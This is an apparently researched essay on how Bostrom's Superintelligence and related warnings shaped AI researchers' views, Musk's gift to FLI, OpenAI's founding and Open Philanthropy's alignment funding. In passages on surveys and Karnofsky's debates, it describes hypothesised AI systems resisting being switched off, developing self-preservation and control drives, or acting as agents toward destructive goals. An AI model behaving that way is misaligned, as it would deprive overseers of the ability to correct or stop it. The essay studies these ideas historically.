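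There is good evidence from the time that researchers dismissed the book. Krueger's claim that it started the conversation rests more on his memory, although the email thread supports it. The thread's immediate subjects were an open letter and press coverage, and by then Elon Musk had also promised $10 million for research. Russell had begun speaking up before the book came out, on a panel at an AI conference in 2013, and he published a joint warning with Stephen Hawking and Tegmark in April 2014. So even without the book, AI researchers would probably have had to respond to such warnings, though perhaps later and with less press attention.

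Two meetings allow a rough comparison of researchers' attitudes before and after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2009, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to consider the long-term consequences of their work. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the meeting, told The New Yorker that the mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". At FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, participants were willing to listen to Bostrom, and many prominent researchers signed the resulting letter, which called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". But most of the breakthroughs in deep learning also happened between the two meetings, and The New Yorker treats them as the main change. The guest lists differed too, since FLI had also invited people who already worked on AI safety.

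### What 97 researchers told Vael Gates

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the core arguments for AI risk. Each was interviewed individually for 40 to 60 minutes. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The invitations offered payment and did not mention AI safety. Few people accepted, and Gates acknowledged that this biased the sample towards friendly researchers.

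Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* that 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. By the time of the interviews, six of the seven trade books had been published, and *Superintelligence* had been out for almost eight years. The books had not made even the term "AI alignment" familiar to most of the people best qualified to work on the problem.

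Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and whether they will have reasons to prevent anyone from switching them off. Opinion was fairly evenly split on both questions. Sceptics expected developers to solve the problem as part of their ordinary work, to catch it in testing, or to choose goals that did not cause it. Some pointed out that people also have badly aligned goals. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI.

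Beliefs about timing mattered again. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that expecting human-level AI at some point is almost a precondition for worrying about it. Of the 97 researchers, 22% thought it would never happen, usually because they could not see current progress leading to it.

Only 13 of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment were potentially interested. Nearly all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or an incentive. Gates came to think that many researchers took the question to be about whether they had room for a project close to their existing work. Someone recruiting them would therefore need a list of concrete technical problems, which a trade book seldom provides.

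Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the participants and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or roughly a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that dozen had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, although Gates had not asked everyone. The result is impressive for an hour's talk with a stranger, but there was no comparison group, the participants were reporting on themselves to their interviewer, and "something new" could have been as small as reading a paper.

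Conversation can also lead researchers to books. Stanford HAI's announcement of Gates's talk on these interviews, *HAI Weekly Seminar Vael Gates*, listed *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and *The Precipice* as reading. A researcher who attended could then have read Russell's *Human Compatible* as a follow-up.

### Which texts researchers preferred

Gates then worked with Collin Burns to test written and recorded introductions to AI safety on about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* reports how these researchers rated eight items from 1 to 7 on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. The table gives the overall order of preference.

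| Rank | Author | What participants read or watched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Blog posts on how AI changes in kind as it grows |
| 2 | Vael Gates | A talk about the 97 interviews |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | An appeal to language-processing researchers to engage with safety |
| 4 | John Schulman | Replies to common arguments about alignment |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | A short essay from 2014 |
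| 6 | Paul Christiano | A talk surveying alignment research |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | An explanation of how deep learning could produce misaligned systems |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | A talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written by and for people like themselves. Participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear. This fits what Krueger remembers of the reaction to *Superintelligence*, which he calls "bone-dry philosophy" by the standards of popular science. Some people in AI safety see the same weakness. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 of them what mistakes the field had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument, being insular and putting people off with extreme views. McLean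 could not interview anyone from MIRI, which several of the 17 criticised.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second, while Christiano's survey of technical work came sixth. First and second place scored 5.7 and 5.4 for liking, a difference that a reader of the Gates and Burns study calculated could easily be due to chance. Everyone received the material in the same order with each author's name attached, so Steinhardt's standing in the field may have raised his score.

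The larger difficulty is that researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the study noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. The two lowest-ranked authors argue most directly for the danger. Participants may have objected to the conclusion rather than the style. If so, a gentler text would win approval by leaving out what a recruiter most needs to convey. Bengio took *Human Compatible* seriously but carried on as before. Krakovna, however, told AI Impacts in *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* that about 60% of her view of the risk rests on conceptual arguments, even though her doctorate is in a technical subject. Philosophical writing may appeal to fewer researchers but still lead some of them to change careers.

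### What experts knew a decade after *Superintelligence*

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, and found that many still did not know the basic vocabulary of AI risk. About 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and 21% had that level of familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The abstract reports this 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but the true share was higher, because another 16% knew a little about it and some of the rest recognised the name.

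More respondents accepted the idea than knew the term for it. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field did not ask where they got these views, which could have come from a trade book, the news or colleagues.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Ten respondents were safety researchers, who know the term and worry about the risks because of their work, and they may have produced part of the correlation. Worried people might also seek out the literature. Only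 about 10% of the people Field emailed replied.

Field also tried to change respondents' minds. Each rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one randomly chosen passage, which took less than five minutes. The passages came from Russell's 2014 essay, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and, as a control, a WIRED article that didn't discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four, but it produced no measurable change in their beliefs. Only 87 people finished the readings, about 22 for each passage, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Someone who spends a week with *Human Compatible* might also react differently.

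## Superintelligence, Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Few AI researchers welcomed *Superintelligence*, but some wealthy readers admired it. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and gave $10 million to AI safety research five months later. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended it early in 2015, and he and Musk had co-founded OpenAI by the end of that year. This is the strongest single case that a trade book influenced funding. Musk's beliefs before he read the book are also well documented.

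| Date | Event | Connection that people drew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Demis Hassabis warns Musk about AI, and Musk invests in DeepMind | None possible: the book was not out |
| Late 2013 | Musk tries to stop Google from buying DeepMind | None possible |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* goes on sale in Britain | |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk recommends it on Twitter | The book |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI holds its conference in Puerto Rico | |
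| 15 January 2015 | FLI announces Musk's $10 million gift | The researchers' open letter |
| Early 2015 | Altman recommends *Superintelligence* on his blog | The book |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman suggests a new AI laboratory to Musk | Google |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI awards nearly $7 million in grants | Oxford mentions the book |
| 11 December 2015 | Altman, Musk and their colleagues announce OpenAI | Google and DeepMind |

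### From the tweet to the grants

On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that people should be very careful with AI, which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* also reprints a second tweet, in which he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence but thought this increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

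The next day, Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that the English edition was still a month away, meaning the American release, since British shops had sold the book from July. Musk was advertising it before most Americans could buy it. The New Yorker notes that it was a New York Times bestseller by the end of the year, and Musk probably contributed to those sales. If one of the buyers went on to work on alignment, Musk deserves part of the credit that a survey would give to Bostrom.

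The tweet also brought publicity to the institutes. Two days later, CSER noted in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) that news outlets covering the story had named CSER and FHI among the few centres studying such risks.

FLI's conference followed in January. Its guests included AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics, and it aimed to identify research that would help people benefit from AI while avoiding the pitfalls, according to FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015). More than a dozen outlets, including the BBC and the Financial Times, covered the open letter that FLI organised.

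When Musk announced his gift, he gave the letter as his reason and did not mention Bostrom. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

The book may still have played a part. The research priorities that FLI published with the letter cite *Superintelligence*, so Musk was partly endorsing Bostrom's ideas indirectly. He also had a reason to stress the researchers, because FLI wanted to present AI safety as ordinary science, and a list of eminent computer scientists did that better than a philosopher's bestseller. Still, Musk had publicly praised the book only five months earlier and could easily have mentioned it again.

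On 22 January, FLI invited applications from AI researchers and people in economics, law, ethics and policy. On 1 July it awarded nearly $7 million, about four times what MIRI and FHI together had spent in 2014, although the grants covered several years. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which also changed its mind about AI.

The largest grant, about £1 million (roughly $1.5 million), went to FHI and CSER for a joint research centre and made up more than a fifth of the round. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a planned team of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts who would work on technical problems and policy. Three other projects at Oxford won funding. Russell received a grant for research on getting machines to learn human values, and MIRI received one for its mathematical work.

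Oxford wrote that FHI's growth "follows" Bostrom's bestselling book, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed. This says only that the growth came after the book, and Oxford had an interest in promoting both the book and the institute. FHI was already one of the field's two main organisations, so it would have been a strong applicant even if Bostrom, its director, had never written for the public. His new fame may have made it easier for FLI to defend choosing FHI, but applications also went through an academic review.

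Among the best-known recipients, FHI grew for some years and closed in 2024, while MIRI later gave up most of its technical research and now campaigns against building superintelligence. Russell opened CHAI in 2016. Owain Evans led one of the smaller Oxford projects, on inferring people's values from their behavior, and later set up a research group in Berkeley that studies how language models become misaligned.

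All of them were interested in AI risk before FLI funded them. Any new people the programme brought into the field are more likely to be among the less famous computer scientists who tried a safety project because someone would fund it. Cecilia Tilli of FHI took the roughly 300 applications as a sign of "rapidly growing interest", but they may partly show that academics apply for money when a new source appears. Comparing the later work of the successful and unsuccessful applicants would help separate the two explanations.

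### What Musk knew before he read Bostrom

Musk had learned about the danger from Hassabis, who was building AI. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes Hassabis's visit to Musk's rocket factory in 2012, soon after the two met at a conference. In the canteen, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might surpass people and even decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

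He soon began raising the subject, "almost obsessively" in Isaacson's words, with his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who was dismissive. Isaacson places their fiercest argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that AI without safeguards might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page replied that if machines became conscious and surpassed people, this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and he accused Musk of being biased towards his own species.

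At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a former PayPal colleague, tried to raise the money to prevent it. At a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in a closet arguing with Hassabis over Skype. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

Musk had also invested in Vicarious, another company trying to build human-level AI. In June 2014, two months before the tweet, he told CNBC that he had put money into both companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a profit. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there".

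So when Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, he had already believed for about two years that AI might destroy humanity, and had acted on that belief. The book may have given him better arguments and a respectable text to show other people. It may also have made him more alarmed, since he went from saying "potentially a dangerous outcome" in a television interview in June to comparing AI to nuclear weapons on Twitter in August, but people tend to be blunter on Twitter.

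Bostrom could have reached Musk earlier, through Hassabis. Hassabis spoke at the FHI conference in January 2011 where attendees received a draft of the book, so he may have read some of it before he alarmed Musk in 2012. But he probably didn't need the draft to take AI risk seriously. In Mounk's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a history of DeepMind, says that Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg first met at a lecture on AI safety, before they started the company in 2010.

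Without *Superintelligence*, Musk would probably still have given money to AI safety. After Google bought DeepMind, he began hosting dinners about how to counter Google and make AI safer, and in May 2015 he met President Obama to argue for regulation. Isaacson's account of these events doesn't mention Bostrom. The book could have affected the timing or size of the $10 million gift, or helped FLI persuade prominent researchers to sign its letter, but no published evidence shows how much.

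### Altman's route to OpenAI

*Superintelligence* may have meant more to Altman, whose earlier views are less well documented. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and said Bostrom's "excellent book" was the best thing he had seen on the topic. He had planned to write only about what people should do, but after friends read his drafts, he realised he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

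Most of Altman's explanation parallels Bostrom's, including the machine that wipes people out while pursuing an unrelated goal and the sudden jump in progress. He added that as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory he had learned that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted. He also offered one of his favourite explanations for the apparent absence of alien life, that intelligent species build machines that destroy them.

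Altman had other sources too. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) stresses the influence of the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation encouraged Altman to steer Y Combinator towards ambitious "hard tech", including AI, and the two men discussed DeepMind's progress. Yudkowsky had considerable influence on Thiel's own early AI investments and had also helped DeepMind's founders to reach him. Ideas about superintelligence were therefore circulating among the people around Altman years before Bostrom's book came out.

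In early March 2015 Altman asked Musk to help draft an open letter urging the American government to regulate AI, according to the *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025), which Musk's lawyers wrote for his later suit against OpenAI. By 25 May Altman had a different idea. He told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he said, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would employ many of the world's top researchers and hold the technology for the world through some kind of nonprofit.

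This message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". A month later, Altman sent a fuller plan for a laboratory of seven to ten people, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it. In his 24 June email, Altman also suggested holding back the letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way.

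Altman proposed himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, for OpenAI's governing board. Altman, Musk and Gates had all endorsed *Superintelligence*. The book was evidently common reading among the people Altman wanted to involve, which helps explain why he could write to Musk about the danger without having to argue that it was real.

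But none of the messages in the collection from May 2015 to September 2016 mentions Bostrom or his book. Many mention DeepMind, the rival OpenAI's founders wrote about when they explained to one another why their company should exist. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The collection is incomplete, and the two sides in a lawsuit chose much of what went into it. People who have all read a book also have little reason to cite it to each other.

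### The trial testimony

Testifying in Oakland on 28 April 2026, Musk gave an even simpler explanation: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he then said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and answered, "An open-source non-profit."

Sources disagree about when this conversation happened, which casts doubt on the story. In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Musk placed it in 2015, whereas Isaacson puts it at the birthday party in 2013. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel happened two years before OpenAI was founded and one year before *Superintelligence* was published. If it happened at a birthday party in 2015, it came too late to be the reason Musk accepted Altman's plan, because he did so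 on 24 June and his birthday is 28 June. The two men argued about AI many times, so Musk may have merged several conversations into one.

Musk also had an interest in how the jury understood OpenAI's origins, because he was suing the company for abandoning its charitable mission and his case was stronger if he had founded it to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk had lost a struggle for control and was now running a competitor, xAI. The court did not settle the question of motive. The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

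Musk's explanation of why he became alarmed about corporate control of AI has stayed the same, though. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reports that he traced his alarm to Google's move to buy DeepMind, and the 2025 complaint also starts there. The complaint describes at length why Musk joined OpenAI and names Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton as people who shared his fears. That account does not mention Bostrom, although naming a famous Oxford philosopher would have been useful.

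### OpenAI's plan and Bostrom's argument

If Musk and Altman had taken their strategy from *Superintelligence*, they would probably have designed a different organisation. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive lead, and that teams racing to build it would be tempted to neglect safety. He favoured cooperation between developers, whereas OpenAI started as a competitor and its founders promised to spread the technology as widely as possible.

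Isaacson writes that they had discussed at dinner whether a few AI systems under corporate control would be safer than many independent ones, and decided in favour of many because the systems could keep one another in check. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy much the same when OpenAI launched. Scott Alexander (2015), a well-known blogger in the rationalist community, quoted that interview in *Should AI Be Open?* to attack the idea. Within about two weeks, a correspondent emailed Musk a link to the essay and warned that publishing everything might make the world less safe.

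Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarised the objection for his colleagues. If AI improved very suddenly at some point, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, OpenAI would, by publishing all its research, help anyone unscrupulous with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this, but answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

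The exchange shows that the founders understood the central argument of *Superintelligence* and gave it some weight. In November 2015 Altman had also planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders wanted to deal with DeepMind first and left the sudden jump for later. The book could have contributed to their belief that superhuman AI was coming and would be dangerous, but their remedy came from elsewhere and fits Musk's quarrel with Google much better.

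### The first safety teams

The people who started safety research inside the two companies mostly took up the subject before *Superintelligence*. Legg, the central figure at DeepMind, named AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, ahead of an engineered disease, in a 2011 interview for LessWrong. When Google bought the company in January 2014, six months before Bostrom's book went on sale, Page agreed to set up a safety council. The council met only once, according to Isaacson, and Musk thought it worthless, but DeepMind's leaders clearly did not need the book to prompt them to raise the issue. Victoria Krakovna, an early member of the company's safety team, credits the rationalist community with persuading her.

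OpenAI began without a separate safety team. Its first researchers, such as Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and John Schulman, had made their names in mainstream deep learning, and the emails about hiring them mostly concern salaries and DeepMind's counteroffers. Paul Christiano joined in 2017 and led much of the company's early alignment research. He had attended MIRI's workshops before 2014, and Bostrom discusses one of his proposals in *Superintelligence*, so in this case the researcher influenced the book.

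The book may have helped these teams indirectly. A manager at Google or OpenAI who had read it, or had only heard that Musk and Gates admired it, might have found it easier to approve a post for someone like Krakovna. Such an effect would be hard to find in archives, because the people hired would truthfully name other influences.

### Did the warnings speed up AI development?

Some people who worry about AI think the warnings backfired. A book about a machine powerful enough to rule the world can give readers a reason to build it first instead of a reason not to build it. Altman moved from caution to wanting to build it first in under three months, asking for regulation in March 2015 and proposing a laboratory in May.

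People worried about AI's dangers founded several AI companies. In his interview with Mounk, Mallaby describes a "competitive safety thing" in which Musk and Altman meant OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, and the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic meant it to be safer than OpenAI. Musk later started xAI after years of publicly declaring his fear of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes OpenAI's founding to distrust. According to Windows Central, he says Hassabis had planned to reach human-level AI first and use Google's lead to improve the safeguards, but Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared Hassabis would become a dictator and started OpenAI instead. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years later and did not witness these events, but Musk's emails about DeepMind support his account of the distrust.

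Musk now accepts much of this criticism. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance, but that doing so had sped up the race, partly because Anthropic later split off from OpenAI. The News International reports that he concluded every path in AI now leads to faster development. Musk is not neutral about OpenAI, but he was also criticising his own decision.

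The release of ChatGPT in 2022 is the best evidence that OpenAI changed the pace of AI development. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history of DeepMind recounts that AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Once the public had taken to it, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have existed without Musk and Altman's decision to found OpenAI in 2015.

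Defenders of the warnings can answer that the contest had started before anyone read *Superintelligence*. Deep learning began advancing rapidly in 2012. Facebook outbid Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see AI as more important than virtual reality. OpenAI emails from February 2016 describe fierce competition for researchers. Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million, while Apple was "a bit desperate". These companies wanted better products and were not motivated by fear of extinction.

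This answer is good but incomplete. Facebook could pay large sums for experts in image recognition without trying to build human-level AI, which was an explicit goal at very few places in 2015. A third well-funded laboratory might eventually have appeared anyway, but a more cautious company might have made OpenAI's choices later, especially the choice to release a chatbot to everyone. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His reviewer is unconvinced, and thinks that Musk and Altman started it for reasons that had little to do with competition from China, which companies now often use as an excuse.

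Others accept that the warnings produced new companies but argue that the result was still good, because someone was going to build powerful AI and the leaders might otherwise have been firms with no interest in the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have employed many alignment researchers and published much of their work. Whether that compensates for lost time depends on how much their research has reduced the risk, which nobody can yet measure, and on whether the founders' concern survives commercial pressure. OpenAI's history is not encouraging on the second point. Its founders described it as free from any need to make a financial return, but it set up a for-profit arm within about four years.

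The charge is also much stronger against the early warnings in general than against the trade books. DeepMind was founded in 2010, three years before the first of the seven books was published. Yudkowsky's talks and essays influenced Thiel, who invested in DeepMind, and Hassabis alarmed Musk in person. *Superintelligence* was published after Google had bought DeepMind and Musk had tried to stop the sale. Without the book, Musk would still have wanted a rival to Google. Altman might have been slower to take up the idea of a rival, or less certain that AI was worth his time, but he too had heard about DeepMind from Thiel.

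People who credit *Superintelligence* with Musk's $10 million gift to FLI or blame it for OpenAI rarely mention both. The evidence is similar in each case. Musk publicly recommended the book, then within months made a large decision for which he gave other reasons. If the book deserves some of the credit for the gift, it deserves a similar share of the responsibility for OpenAI, to which Musk gave at least $38 million.

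## How the main grantmakers came to fund alignment

The grants that FLI made with Musk's money were due to run out in 2018, according to AI Impacts. Most of the charitable money after that came from Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and from Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, both came across the argument about AI risk in 2007. Tallinn accepted it and began to donate, while Karnofsky resisted it for years and later gave *Superintelligence* much of the credit for changing his mind.

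### Karnofsky's objections

In 2007 Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar. That year he met people who would later join the effective altruism movement and who introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas and the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He accepted more of the argument than his later criticism might suggest. In a June 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think a donor could do much good by supporting the institute.

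In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), Karnofsky writes that his main reason was the lack of expert support. He felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he looked to people with relevant expertise, and almost none of them endorsed the ideas. He concluded that computer scientists probably had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. He also distrusted the institute, whose staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else.

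By 2011 Karnofsky had a guess about the experts' counterargument. The institute assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent, which pursues a goal by acting in the world. He thought developers could build a tool instead. In an exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, he compared such a tool to Google Maps, which displays a route and offers a different one if the driver asks, but never drives the car. An AI that only predicted the results of actions and printed its predictions would have no reason to seize control of anything.

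Tallinn replied that this arrangement would be unstable because someone could write a short program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best next step towards a goal and carried out each answer. The program and the tool together would be an agent. His example was a program that queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world, which the institute's research would do little to prevent.

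*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) collected these objections and explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and largely agreed. He said the complaints were either correct or wrong in ways the institute had not yet explained clearly.

### The reaction to *Superintelligence*

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He began to suspect that their colleagues had no strong counterarguments to concerns about AI risk. Most seemed uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, much as Krueger found in Bengio's laboratory. In January 2014 Karnofsky's team began a short investigation, and by the end of April it had interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. In June, a month before *Superintelligence*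 went on sale, he wrote that researchers were probably neglecting the problem without good reason, and that if so he hoped to make it a priority.

In his 2016 account, Karnofsky calls the book's publication and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update" on the question. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, it drew much favourable attention, including from public figures, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Friends in AI research gave Karnofsky the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms weak, and no AI researcher he read made the argument about tools and agents that he had made himself.

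The book changed Karnofsky's mind even though he already knew its argument. He had believed that experts had a good answer to it, and the publicity around a bestseller gave them a reason to give that answer. When they did not, he stopped believing that it existed. A paper in a philosophy journal would hardly have given experts the same reason to respond, so it probably mattered that Bostrom reached a wide public. An open letter from famous scientists might have had a similar effect.

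This was weaker evidence than Karnofsky took it to be. Scientists who think a subject is silly seldom write careful rebuttals of it, so a shortage of good rebuttals does not show that none are possible. Russell had also described similar worries to GiveWell in February 2014, five months before the book went on sale, so his agreement was not entirely a reaction to it. GiveWell's notes of that conversation mention Bostrom's paperclip argument.

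GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the report that came out of the investigation, used similar reasoning about the open letter from FLI's Puerto Rico conference. GiveWell saw the letter as a reason for concern whether or not the signatories meant to support research on keeping control of advanced AI. In its view, if they did, the danger deserved to be taken more seriously, and if they didn't, their signing suggested that experts were not paying attention. Only a persuasive rebuttal could have counted against the concern. To its credit, GiveWell looked for one by approaching senior computer scientists and attending the conference.

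### Conferences, colleagues and AI progress

Several of Karnofsky's other reasons had little to do with the book. He had paused the investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference, and he calls what he learned from it "another major update". The conference confirmed his suspicion that there were no strong counterarguments.

Progress in AI also undermined Karnofsky's argument about tools. He came to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also assumed that people could inspect how an advanced program reached its answers, but this is very hard with deep learning. He had known he might be wrong on both points, but thought it unlikely until he learned more about these methods and saw how excited researchers were about them.

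Karnofsky's remaining reasons were that he had come to trust the effective altruism movement more, that he had become more willing to back speculative long-term projects after studying the history of philanthropy, and that MIRI had dealt with some of the management problems he had criticised. The shorter version on Open Philanthropy's website, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), lists only three influences on his view of AI risk: getting to know AI researchers, seeing how people received *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from Puerto Rico.

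He does not list his scientific advisers among his reasons, though they were close to the decision. GiveWell's 2015 report names Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, as its main advisers on the subject. They suggested research topics and thought success on some of them could reduce the danger. Amodei was skeptical at first. In a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky and Tallinn, he said the idea of "friendly AI" was so vague that it probably would not apply to whatever actually happened. By August 2015, Muehlhauser had left MIRI and was working for GiveWell as a research analyst.

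GiveWell gave Bostrom's book a smaller role in its 2015 report than Karnofsky did a year later. It recommended the book to newcomers as the most detailed argument for one kind of AI risk, but did not endorse all of it and suggested Tim Urban's posts on *Wait But Why* as an easier introduction. In describing its own investigation, GiveWell mentioned the book only as something it kept up with while waiting for the conference. This may be because the report set out the case for the cause, while Karnofsky was explaining how he had changed his mind.

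The book's success also gave Karnofsky a reason not to fund work on AI risk, because Open Philanthropy prefers problems that other donors neglect. He feared that the publicity, the open letter and Musk's gift meant AI risk was no longer neglected. But applicants to FLI's grant round had asked for nearly $100 million, which suggested that the field still needed money. After contributing to that round, Open Philanthropy hired Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, to survey the field.

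During 2015 Karnofsky also came to expect powerful AI sooner. By 2016, according to Open Philanthropy, he was arguing that there was a better than 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036. He used the term for AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That spring he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for the year. He cited its importance, how little attention it received, and the reasonable prospects of progress.

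Karnofsky's testimony is better evidence for a book's influence than anything connecting Bostrom to Musk's gift. He led Open Philanthropy, named the book within about two years, said it had surprised him, and had no financial interest in its sales. He also wrote that his change of mind was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to take up the cause. But he can speak only for himself, and Moskovitz and Tuna, who provided the money, may have had other reasons.

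Without the book, Open Philanthropy would probably still have started funding AI safety, perhaps a year or two later. Karnofsky was leaning toward funding it in June 2014, deep learning would have kept improving, and FLI would probably have held a conference. The delay might have been longer if the book also made researchers more willing to attend that conference or sign its letter. In money alone, a year's delay would have cost the field a few million dollars at most, since it spent only about $6.6 million in 2016. That much could matter a great deal at that stage, as Open Philanthropy's first large grant to a university shows.

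### The grant to Stuart Russell's centre

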